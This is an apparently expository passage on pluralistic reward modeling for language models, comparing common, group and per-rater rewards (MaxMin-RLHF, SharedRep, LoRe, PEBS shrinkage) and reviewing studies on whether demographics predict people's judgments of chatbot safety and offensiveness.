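Suppose the 1,200 people in the running example now compare blunt answers with diplomatic ones. The three basic models differ only in who shares a reward:

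$$\text{everyone: } r(x,y) \qquad\quad \text{group } g\text{: } r_g(x,y) \qquad\quad \text{rater } i\text{: } r_i(x,y)$$

A common reward uses every comparison but averages away disagreement. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that training pushes its predicted probability toward

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_g \eta_g \, p_g(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

where η is each group's share of the data. Say one group supplies 80 percent of the comparisons and 30 percent of its members prefer the blunt answer, while 90 percent of the other group prefer it. The average is 42 percent, which corresponds to a reward difference of −0.32. The reward model therefore scores the diplomatic answer higher for everyone, including the group in which nine out of ten people prefer the blunt one.

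These weights are shares of the data, not of the population. A developer can correct them by weighting the comparisons, as in poststratification, but the result is still a single average. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof that standard RLHF implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every other option a voter ranks below it. Under this rule, the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included.

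Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the gap between the common reward and a group's own reward. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls. Collecting more data with the same mix of groups does not reduce the bound, just as adding respondents does not reduce the error of complete pooling.

They tested a common reward on two groups of users that GPT-4 simulated, mixing the groups in different proportions.

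| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. An overall score can hide this, since the two accuracies in the last row, weighted 10 to 1, average 68.9 percent, about the same as the 68.6 percent for equal groups.

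Fitting a separate reward model to each group avoids averaging across groups, but each model learns only from its own group's comparisons and still averages over differences within the group. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, add that developers have to specify the groups in advance. If new raters fit none of the groups, developers have to train another reward model or retrain the existing ones.

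Fitting a separate reward for each rater avoids both kinds of averaging, but few raters make enough comparisons to fit one. The table below shows how many numbers a developer would have to estimate with 4,096 features, a typical figure for a medium-sized language model.

| Rewards to fit | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| One for everyone | 4,096 |
| One for each of 60 cells | 245,760 |
| One for each of 1,200 raters | 4,915,200 |
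| Ten shared rewards and ten weights for each of 1,200 raters | 52,960 |

The last row describes a compromise in which raters differ only in how they weight a few shared rewards.

### Separate group rewards and the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF was an early attempt to protect minorities in preference training. It first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups without using their demographics:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
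2. Assign each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
3. Refit each model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

In a simulation with two groups of equal size, this procedure sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Real raters are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the language model for whichever group was worst off:

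$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the language model being trained, and the last term penalizes it for moving far from its starting point, π_ref. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

In one test, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60.0 percent by the other's. Training on a common reward gave 55.1 and 45.1 percent with a 10-to-1 mixture of the two groups, and 56.0 and 52.0 percent with a 1-to-1 mixture. The 1-to-1 mixture is the fairer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the group rewards to equal numbers of users from each group. The test used only 50 requests, so differences of a few points could be chance.

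MaxMin-RLHF uses both extremes of the shrinkage weight ω. It fits each group's reward only to that group's data, as if ω were 1, and gives each rater the group's reward unchanged, as if ω were 0. The worst-group objective determines which group's reward guides training, but it does not make that reward more accurate. It can even make noise more harmful, because the group that appears worst off may only be the one whose reward the developer has underestimated most.

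Preference comparisons alone can't determine which group is worst off. Adding 5 to every reward in one group would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but the group might no longer have the lowest reward. A developer has to fix a common zero point, for example by measuring each group's reward relative to the original model's answers, and that choice affects which group the method protects.

### Features that groups share

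Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examined what happens to MaxMin-RLHF when the worst-off group is also small. In their version of its movie review experiment, the minority needed about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. They proposed estimating part of each group's reward from everyone's comparisons. If θ holds the feature weights that define group g's reward, then

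$$\theta_g = B\, w_g$$

All groups share the matrix B, whose K columns represent traits such as conciseness. Each group has its own K mixing weights w, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. A small group therefore needs only enough data to estimate these K weights, rather than thousands of feature weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas the bound for separate rewards shrinks only as the group's own data grows. Their bound is too optimistic for very small groups. If a group has no comparisons, its mixing weights can't be estimated, however much data the other groups supply. The proof bounds an average over all comparisons, and a small group contributes little to that average.

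The experiments again used simulated groups. In the first, both groups liked concise movie reviews, and the minority also wanted positive ones. In the second, both wanted correct solutions to math problems, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic explanations. The figures are the minority's average scores. On this measure, a policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for math.

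| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

In the math results, sharing helps when the minority is small and separate rewards do better once it has more data, which looks like the trade-off behind partial pooling. But the scores don't follow the minority's share closely. MaxMin did better with a 1 percent minority than with a 5 percent one, and SharedRep did best with the smallest minority. Differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

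Sharing helped even though the formula placed no limit on which rewards the models could represent. With two groups and at least two columns, the columns of B can be the two groups' own feature weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues used 2 columns for reviews and 16 for math. The benefit must therefore have come from how the shared layers trained. The formula limits the rewards only when there are more groups than columns.

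### Individual weights on a few shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take the same idea down to individual raters, who far outnumber the shared parts. Rater i's reward is a weighted average of M shared reward functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{im}\, R_m(x,y), \qquad w_{im} \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_{im} = 1$$

Training fits the shared functions and each rater's weights together. It averages the loss within each rater first, so a prolific rater counts no more than anyone else. For a new rater, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only that rater's M weights. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls a shared representation with individual linear weights the standard model in personalization research.

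Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM with 643 training raters and 643 new ones, using about four comparisons from each rater. PAL, an earlier method, represents each rater as a mixture of prototypes.

| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Training raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| One common reward | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

A ten-point gain for new raters is surprising, because four comparisons provide little information about a person. In a summarization dataset with far more comparisons per rater (150 for each training rater and 50 for each new one), LoRe's overall lead over a common reward was only 2.8 points. It did much better with simulated users, at 93.8 against 86.4 percent for the most diverse set, but those users' preferences were constructed as weighted averages of ten reward models, the form LoRe assumes.

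A later study, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), casts more doubt on the PRISM result. It separates a direction that all raters share from a direction specific to each rater. The individual directions did not reliably improve predictions on PRISM or on Community Alignment, a multilingual preference dataset. Adapting to new raters from a few examples never beat the shared direction alone. The paper attributes this null result to what its method could recover from the data, and does not conclude that individual preferences are absent.

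The two studies used different setups, so neither refutes the other. Giving every rater in LoRe the same average weights would test whether its gain comes from personalization. A weighted average of linear rewards is a single linear reward, so this version would be no more flexible than the common reward it is compared with. If its accuracy for new raters stayed near 71 percent, the gain would have come from the way LoRe trains, not from personalization.

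LoRe shares information across raters by limiting the number of shared functions. With one function, everyone has the same reward, and adding functions brings each rater's reward closer to a separate fit. But the limit is the same for a rater with 4 comparisons as for one with 400, whereas ω rises with the amount of data. The fitting step also doesn't pull a new rater's weights toward the average, so a handful of comparisons can put all the weight on one function. A penalty on the distance from the average weights would make LoRe more like partial pooling.

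The ban on negative weights also limits what LoRe can represent. If one shared function rewards bluntness, LoRe can set that function's weight to zero for a rater who dislikes bluntness, but it can't represent the dislike unless another function rewards tact. Freedman therefore allows negative weights in a version of the method where the individual rewards vote on answers.

A closer relative of MRP uses recorded facts about the rater, such as age and region. In a model that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is

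$$r(x,y \mid v) = v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y)$$

where v holds those facts, φ the features of the request and answer, and Θ a matrix that all raters share. A developer can use it to predict the preferences of someone who has made no comparisons, which LoRe doesn't allow. However, two raters with the same recorded attributes always get the same reward. An individual term that shrinks toward zero would let them differ as evidence accumulates.

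### Shrinking each rater's slope and offset

Raj applies the shrinkage weight directly to individual raters. His method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), leaves the common reward model unchanged and adjusts only how its output translates into each person's scores. Some people rarely give less than 70 out of 100, and others use the whole scale. PEBS describes rater j's score for item i as

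$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, \hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The slope α is the number of points by which this rater's score rises when the reward r̂ rises by one. The offset β is the score the rater gives when the reward is zero, and ε is the remaining error. The method has five steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. Fit a separate line to each rater's scores by ordinary regression.
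3. Calculate the sampling variance of each slope. If σ² is the variance of the remaining error and n the number of ratings, this is V = σ² / (n × the variance of the rewards that rater j scored).
4. Estimate τ², the variance of the true slopes across raters, by the same subtraction as for survey cells.
5. Move each slope toward the population's average slope, giving the rater's own slope the weight ω. Treat the offsets in the same way.

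V measures how much a person's fitted line would vary with a different set of ratings. On PRISM, Raj estimated a variance of 115.7 for the offsets and a standard deviation of 23.5 points for the remaining error. If the rewards are centered on zero for each rater, the sampling variance of an offset is 23.5² / n, so ω is 0.51 with 5 ratings and 0.81 with 20. For a rater whose scores average 20 points above the common line, PEBS would therefore raise the offset by about 10 points after 5 ratings and 16 after 20.

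Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters with between 6 and 144 ratings each, predicting scores that the fit had not used.

| Calibration | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One common line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58 percent compared with the common line. Most of this came from giving each rater a separate line, which removed 1.79 points, and shrinkage removed another 0.40. Even the best method was typically off by 23 points, so a rater's habits with the scale explain only a small part of that person's scores.

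Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.46 percent reduction, and the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. PEBS therefore mostly learns how generously each person scores, which helps in interpreting scores but doesn't show what kinds of answers a person likes.

The improvement was smaller in stricter tests, at 7.55 percent when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones and 5.88 percent when he held out whole conversations. In the second of these tests, a method from *P-GenRM* (2026) did better, at 8.13 percent. It groups raters into prototypes learned from their behavior and fits a line for each prototype, but it needs extra computation during use. This suggests that well-chosen groups can predict scores better than one cell per person, although the methods also differ in other ways.

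### What the calibration cannot fix

PEBS cannot change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps rewards in the same order. If the reward model scores a diplomatic answer above a blunt one, it will do so for every rater, including those who prefer bluntness. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but the accuracy on pairs was 68.34 percent with and without it. LoRe, by contrast, can reverse the order for individual raters.

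The calibration still matters when a developer uses the size of a score. If an answer must reach 60 points to count as appropriate, a change in offset can determine whether it passes for a given rater. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of rewards. Raj reports that training against the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training against the calibrated reward did not.

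Raj also used the calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new language models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on new raters' comparisons rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But calibration can't reorder the two answers in a rater's pair, so the uncorrected reward would assign almost the same labels. Crediting the gain to shrinkage would require comparing it with the gain from relabeling by the uncorrected reward.

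PEBS is also limited when a rater has given few ratings. If a rater has given none, PEBS uses the common line. With about three ratings, its predictions are worse than the common line's, and they become better only at five. Separate lines need about 20 ratings per rater to predict as well as the common line. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five ratings.

A likely cause of the bad results near three ratings is that PEBS has to estimate the variances and fit a two-parameter line to three points. If the three rewards lie close together, the slope can be very wrong. The shrinkage formula alone doesn't explain the results, because with known variances, partial pooling has a lower expected error than complete pooling at any sample size.

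PEBS also failed with some base models, though this evidence doesn't come from individual raters. HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored answers, doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. When he trained the reward model to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence scores by 42 percent with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171 percent with Llama-3-8B and 110 percent with Yi-1.5-34B. In the two failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to every answer, which leaves little variation for estimating a slope, but Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause.

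The results with real people were more consistent. PEBS reduced the error with three different reward models on both PRISM and PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 harm ratings by 100 people. It did almost nothing for MultiPref, where raters used a five-point scale. Raj's formula predicted an 18 percent reduction in error there, but the actual reduction was 0.5 percent. He attributes the gap to the fact that the method assumes scores are normally distributed.

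### The raters whom shrinkage makes worse off

On PRISM, PEBS predicted the scores of 392 raters, or 28.1 percent, less accurately than the common line did. Raj presents these worse predictions as the usual drawback of shrinkage for rare, truly extreme raters. He warns that raters with few ratings, whose estimates shrinkage moves most, may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

The warning is sound, but the 28.1 percent figure mostly measures something else. Suppose a rater's true offset is d points from the average. Relative to the common line, shrinkage raises the expected squared error only if

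$$d^2 < \frac{\tau^2 V}{\tau^2 + 2V}$$

These raters are close to the average, so the common line already fits them well, and PEBS adds noise from their few ratings. With Raj's variances and 20 ratings per rater, the condition covers everyone within about 4.3 points of the average, or 31 percent of raters if the offsets follow a bell curve. One would therefore expect a figure near 28 percent even if the method worked exactly as intended.

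Raters far from the average usually do better under PEBS than under the common line, because PEBS moves their estimates in the right direction, but they do worse than under a separate line. If a rater's true offset is 25 points above average, PEBS would on average place it about 14 points above with 6 ratings and 22 points above with 40. Raj found that shrinkage beat separate lines for 77.3 percent of raters, so the truly unusual raters are more likely to be among the remaining 22.7 percent. That group will also include some raters whose separate lines did better by luck.

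Both harms are worse for people with few ratings. If members of an underrepresented group typically provide six ratings while others provide forty, the ordinary members get noisier calibrations and the unusual ones get calibrations better suited to other people. The errors are most serious if the group's members share a habit, such as scoring 15 points lower than everyone else. PEBS would then overestimate nearly all their scores, and averaging over the group would not remove the error. Shrinking toward the group's own average would help, although Raj found that recorded demographics explain little of the variation between PRISM raters.

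Raj recommends a "minority-rater audit" when decisions depend on such unusual raters, but doesn't specify what it should involve. Two other papers offer ways to define the minority. *PAFO* (2026), which studies fairness in personalized reward models, defines it as the 15 percent of simulated users whose preferences the other users share least. *P-GenRM* calculates accuracy within each learned prototype and averages the results with equal weight. On PRISM this average was 65.2 percent, compared with 65.3 percent across all samples, even though the prototypes varied greatly in size. This suggests that accuracy isn't much worse in small prototypes, but the average could still hide poor results for a demographic minority whose members are spread across several large ones.

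An audit of PEBS should compare each group's errors under the common line, separate lines and shrinkage, because comparing shrinkage only with the common line misses the harm to unusual raters. It should also report whether predictions are systematically too high or too low, and give results separately for raters with few ratings and raters with many. The raters of greatest concern are the hardest to check, because if someone has given six ratings, only one or two can be held out for testing. A developer would have to collect more ratings from some of these raters, and could then see how much their calibrations change as ratings are added.

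## Which attributes and contexts predict what people judge appropriate

Partial pooling makes a fine partition fairly safe, but the partition is useful only if judgments differ between its cells. If approval of blunt answers doesn't vary with age or region, dividing people by age and region only produces 20 noisy estimates of the same number. The running example assumes that cells differ, with a standard deviation of 8 points. In studies of real judgments, demographic attributes usually predict group averages slightly and individual answers hardly at all, and their effects often depend on what people are judging.

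### Differences between groups and within them

For any grouping, the variance of people's answers has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}_g\big(E[y \mid g]\big) + E_g\big[\text{Var}(y \mid g)\big]$$

The total variance is the variance between group averages plus the average variance among members of the same group. The first part's share of the total, written η², is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when the members of each group agree completely.

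In the running example, yes-or-no answers with 50 percent overall approval have a total variance of 2,500 squared percentage points. The variance between cells is 64, so η² is about 0.026. A person's age, region and setting therefore explain less than 3 percent of the variation in individual answers, even though a third of the cells have approval below 42 or above 58 percent.

Even striking group differences leave most of the variation within groups. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, as did 9 of the 25 White raters. Race accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in these 48 judgments. A model that predicted that every Black rater would object and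 no White rater would do so would be wrong about 16 of the 48 raters.

That assumption is an example of the *ecological fallacy*, which here means treating a group's average as the view of each member. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, warns against this fallacy and cites a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson.

Groups can differ by a statistically significant amount even when the people within each group disagree widely. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. But agreement about toxicity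 was low within every group examined. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups.

Some of the variation within groups comes from individual raters answering inconsistently, which no partition of people can predict. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks.

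A developer who wants to match how often a cell approves needs only the cell's average, even if η² is low. The ecological fallacy becomes a problem when the developer uses that average to guess what one user wants, because it doesn't show where that user stands within the cell.

### Race, gender and severity in safety ratings

Homan and colleagues asked 252 raters in India and the United States to judge 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation, answering 16 to 24 questions about the chatbot's last reply. A single "unsafe" answer made the whole reply count as unsafe. The researchers had excluded 31 other raters as unreliable, some flagged for disagreeing with others unusually often. They checked these cases by hand, but this kind of filter can also remove people who sincerely hold unusual views.

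The researchers then fitted multilevel models in which every rater and every conversation had its own intercept. The null model had only these intercepts. They compared the models by a predictive score, which is the sum of the log probabilities that a model would assign to each rating if it were fitted without that rating. Scores closer to zero are better. The second column below covers only conversations that experts had labeled for severity, from benign to extreme.

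| Model | All conversations | Conversations with severity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and conversation only (null) | −56,412 | −35,303 |
| Adding demographic attributes | −47,374 | −26,554 |
| Adding interactions with race | −47,349 | −26,548 |
| Attributes and a separate severity effect for each rater | – | −26,514 |
| Interactions and a separate severity effect for each rater | – | −26,510 |

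The models with attributes also include the phase of data collection (first column) or severity (second column).

The first score probably can't be used to compare models with and without demographic attributes, although it is about 9,000 better with them. The score is a sum over ratings, so a model fitted to fewer ratings automatically gets a better score. The race of 44 raters is unknown, and regression software normally drops observations with missing predictors. If those raters supplied an average number of ratings, they account for about 17,700 of the 101,286. At the null model's average of −0.557 per rating, dropping them would improve the total by about 9,850, more than the whole difference. Homan and colleagues don't report how many ratings each model used, but they warn against comparing the two columns because the data differ.

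The models with and without interactions use the same attributes, so their scores are comparable. The interactions improve the first score by 25. This raises the probability assigned to a typical rating by about 0.03 percent of its value, for example from 60 to 60.02 percent. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two models predict about equally well but emphasize the interactions because they show how attributes combine.

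The evidence for effects of particular demographic combinations is weak. The model has 35 terms for interactions of race with gender, age or education, and only one has a 95 percent interval that excludes the possibility of no effect. That term indicates that East Asian women were less likely to call replies unsafe than their race and gender separately would suggest, but one or two such results could easily occur by chance among 35. Homan and colleagues also highlight Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education, whose odds of rating a reply unsafe were 3.1 times as high as the model would otherwise predict. However, the interval for that estimate runs from 0.8 to 15.7, and the study had only 10 Indigenous raters across all levels of education. None of the models includes country, so some of the apparent difference between South Asian raters and others may be a difference between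 India and the United States.

Interactions could still be useful for a partition despite the small gain of 25. The score is computed by leaving out one rating at a time, so the model still has hundreds of others by the same person, and the rater's intercept already captures most of what race, gender and age could contribute. Interactions might help more in predicting someone who has rated nothing, but testing that would require leaving out all of a rater's ratings.

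Severity is a context variable because it describes what people are judging. Raters in every group were more likely to call a reply unsafe when experts considered the conversation more harmful. Race clearly modified this effect only for Indigenous raters, whose estimated probability of saying "unsafe" rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. Individual differences in this effect mattered more than racial ones. Letting each rater respond differently to severity improved the model's score by 39, while the race interactions improved it by 6, and by only 4 once the model included the individual responses.

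In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for similar effects in four datasets of harmful language. They described each text by features such as its number of hateful words, then tested the effects of these features, the raters' attributes and the interactions between them. Their models pulled small and uncertain effects strongly toward zero, and they kept only effects whose 90 percent intervals excluded zero.

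In two of the datasets, no rater attribute had an effect of its own. In POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, five of the seven remaining effects were features of the text and two were interactions. In one interaction, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Averaging over all comments would largely hide this difference, so partitioning by age alone could miss it.

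An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found effects of raters' attributes. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these effects disappeared in their analysis because their model gives each rater an intercept. POPQUORN has 262 raters with about 50 ratings each. If stable differences between raters account for a fifth of the variation in ratings, treating all 13,036 ratings as independent would make the standard error of a rater attribute's estimated effect less than a third of its correct size.

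Some of these interactions may also be specific to the sample. Maurer and colleagues split the roughly 4,300 raters in another dataset into two demographically similar halves that had rated the same texts, and only about half of the effects appeared in both.

### Do demographics predict the judgments of a new person?

Studies that train language models to predict ratings disagree about whether raters' demographics improve the predictions. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) tested a model with a separate layer for each group of raters who shared an attribute, such as an age band. This model predicted individual ratings no better than a model without demographic information or one that sorted raters into random groups.

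In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of age, gender, race and education. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on the text alone or on the text with the rater's attributes, an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

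For new texts rated by people in the training data, raters' attributes improved predictions, but each rater's identifying number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. Neither helped noticeably when the raters were new.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that attributes mainly improved predictions for raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, with no consistent gain for raters with common combinations. The model had used an unusual profile to identify one person, whose habits it had already learned. In the finest division of the running example, with 1,200 respondents and 3,600 cells, most people would have a cell to themselves. Such a partition could seem to predict judgments very well without showing anything about people who share those attributes.

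Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more favorable conclusion using richer profiles. These also included political ideology, sexuality and, depending on the dataset, attributes such as income or the importance of religion. Their method learns a numerical representation of each profile, moving the representations of raters who agree about a text closer together and those of raters who disagree further apart. They measured success by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of harmful labels a model finds with the share of its harmful predictions that are correct. The size of the gain depended heavily on the system used to convert the text into numbers.

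| Text system | Hate speech, text only | With attributes | Toxicity, text only | With attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin highlight the first row, where the gain is largest. For hate speech, the gain nearly disappears with the other two systems, and scores varied by more than 0.01 between training runs. The toxicity gains are more consistent. However, the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the models with attributes on individual ratings, which may account for some of the gain.

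Zhang and Çöltekin also divided the data into training and test sets by text. At least 2,262 of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test set had contributed to the training data too, and profiles with so many attributes are often unique. The model could therefore have recognized individuals, as in the 2025 study. Zhang and Çöltekin's own explanation for the conflict is that the 2023 design needed more ratings per person than the data contained. Testing their method on new raters would help decide between the two explanations.

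In his analysis of PRISM, Raj compared groups directly, so he couldn't mistake profiles for individuals. He tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the slope and offset that PEBS fits to each rater's scores. After a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each result when there are many tests, only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant (η² = 0.018). For two groups of equal size, this implies a gap of about 3 points on the 100-point scale, while the true offsets of individual raters have a standard deviation of about 11. Raj concludes that demographic groups can't replace calibration for each person. But men and women could have the same offset and still disagree about which answers are appropriate.

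Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that much of the dispute comes from testing predictions for individuals. In their three datasets, no single attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in ratings of the same text, and for chatbot safety none explained more than 1.7 percent. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. Differences this small are hard to detect in individual answers but easier to detect in averages, because averaging removes much of the individual variation. In the running example, differences between cells account for under 3 percent of the variance in single answers but 34 percent in averages of 20 people.

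Wang and colleagues compared language models given only a text with models that were also given the rater's profile and had to reason about the profile's relevance. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive labels and its accuracy on inoffensive labels, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns show mean squared error.

| | Individuals, balanced accuracy | Groups, error | Whole population, error |
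|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, no profile | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted models, with profile | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained models, no profile | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained models, with profile | 0.565 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

The profiles did not help with individuals, but they reduced the error for groups and reduced it even more for the population. The larger gain for the population is odd if the benefit comes from knowing how groups differ, because those differences largely cancel in the population average. The average error across groups is roughly the population error plus a remainder reflecting how errors differ between groups. With profiles, this remainder rose from 0.072 to 0.107 in the prompted models and from 0.078 to 0.106 in the trained ones.

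Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a better estimate of what people in general think. A model that sees only the text has no information to distinguish one rater from another, so the average of its answers tends to be extreme. Adding different profiles varies the answers and makes their average more moderate. This variation also adds random error in small groups, so the larger remainder doesn't prove that the models misjudged the groups. Wang and colleagues found that their models could predict which groups tend to give higher ratings overall. But when a group departed from its usual tendency on a particular text, the models predicted the direction less than 4 percentage points better than chance. Randomly shuffling the profiles among raters would show how much of the improvement depends on giving the models the right profile for each rater.

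Some of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in what the studies test. Attributes help when the test raters are already in the training data or when the target is an average, but they help little in predicting one new person's answer. The type of judgment also matters. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics often fail to explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Maurer et al., Orlikowski et al. and Wang et al. all used the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, so similar findings among them are only partly independent.

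### Whom demographic prompting helps and harms

Developers can also add a demographic profile to a language model's prompt, which requires no additional training. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 models with 43,402 ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings from the relevant group. Even without a profile, the models were closer on average to White raters than to Black or Asian ones, and closest to raters with a college degree.

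Profiles helped nearly all *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. For models further trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero, but profiles helped for some groups and hurt for others. Asking these models to rate offensiveness as a Black person reduced their similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and the reduction was 0.087 for a Black woman.

Occhipinti and colleagues also measured how far each profile moved the average rating. The table shows the results for offensiveness in instruction-trained models, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

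| Profile | Group's actual difference from the average | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the offensiveness of comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models predicted higher ratings for them. For Black raters, the models' predictions shifted in the right direction, but by about 50 percent too much. The shift made the predictions less accurate mainly because the models already overestimated offensiveness, so raising the predicted ratings moved them further from every group's actual ratings.

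The reverse happened with politeness. The models' initial ratings were too low, and profiles tended to raise them, which improved the match. Yet only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A better match for a group can therefore come from correcting an error that affects everyone. To tell whether a model has learned anything about the group, a developer has to compare the change in its ratings with the group's actual difference.

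Wang and colleagues report gains from profiles and Occhipinti and colleagues report harm, but they measured different things. Wang and colleagues had the models reason about the profile before answering and averaged results across groups, so their average gain is compatible with losses for particular groups. Occhipinti and colleagues took the models' immediate answers and reported each group separately.

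### Cells based on past answers, values, communities and settings

If a person's own ratings predict their judgments better than demographics do, a developer could group raters by their past answers, as the sorting step in MaxMin-RLHF and the prototypes in P-GenRM do. Such groups can capture differences that no recorded attribute tracks, but a new user has no past answers, and the groups will look distinct even when they aren't. Suppose 1,200 people answer ten questions by tossing a coin, and a developer puts the half with the most approvals in one group and the rest in another. The groups' approval rates will differ by about 25 points on those ten questions, but only by chance on an eleventh.

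People can also be grouped by their moral values. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which these values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Maurer and colleagues found that people who cared more about protecting the vulnerable from harm gave different toxicity ratings, and the effect appeared in both halves of their dataset. Because they used the same dataset as the research Xu and Jurgens cite, their result is a check on the earlier one, not an independent replication.

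In another dataset, the strongest predictors were whether raters thought a particular comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. These answers nearly restate the toxicity rating, and a developer can't learn them without asking about each comment. There is also no census of moral values or inferred groups that a developer could use to weight a population average.

Online or local communities may also matter because their members understand language that outsiders misread. Xu and Jurgens describe a study in which members of a community labeled gang-related language differently from academics, who may have misunderstood some of the words. If so, averaging the two sets of labels would mix informed judgments with mistakes, and pooling a small community's estimate toward outsiders' answers would introduce those mistakes into it. The developer would do better to recruit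 people who understand the language, even if they are few. One study of one kind of language can't show how often this happens.

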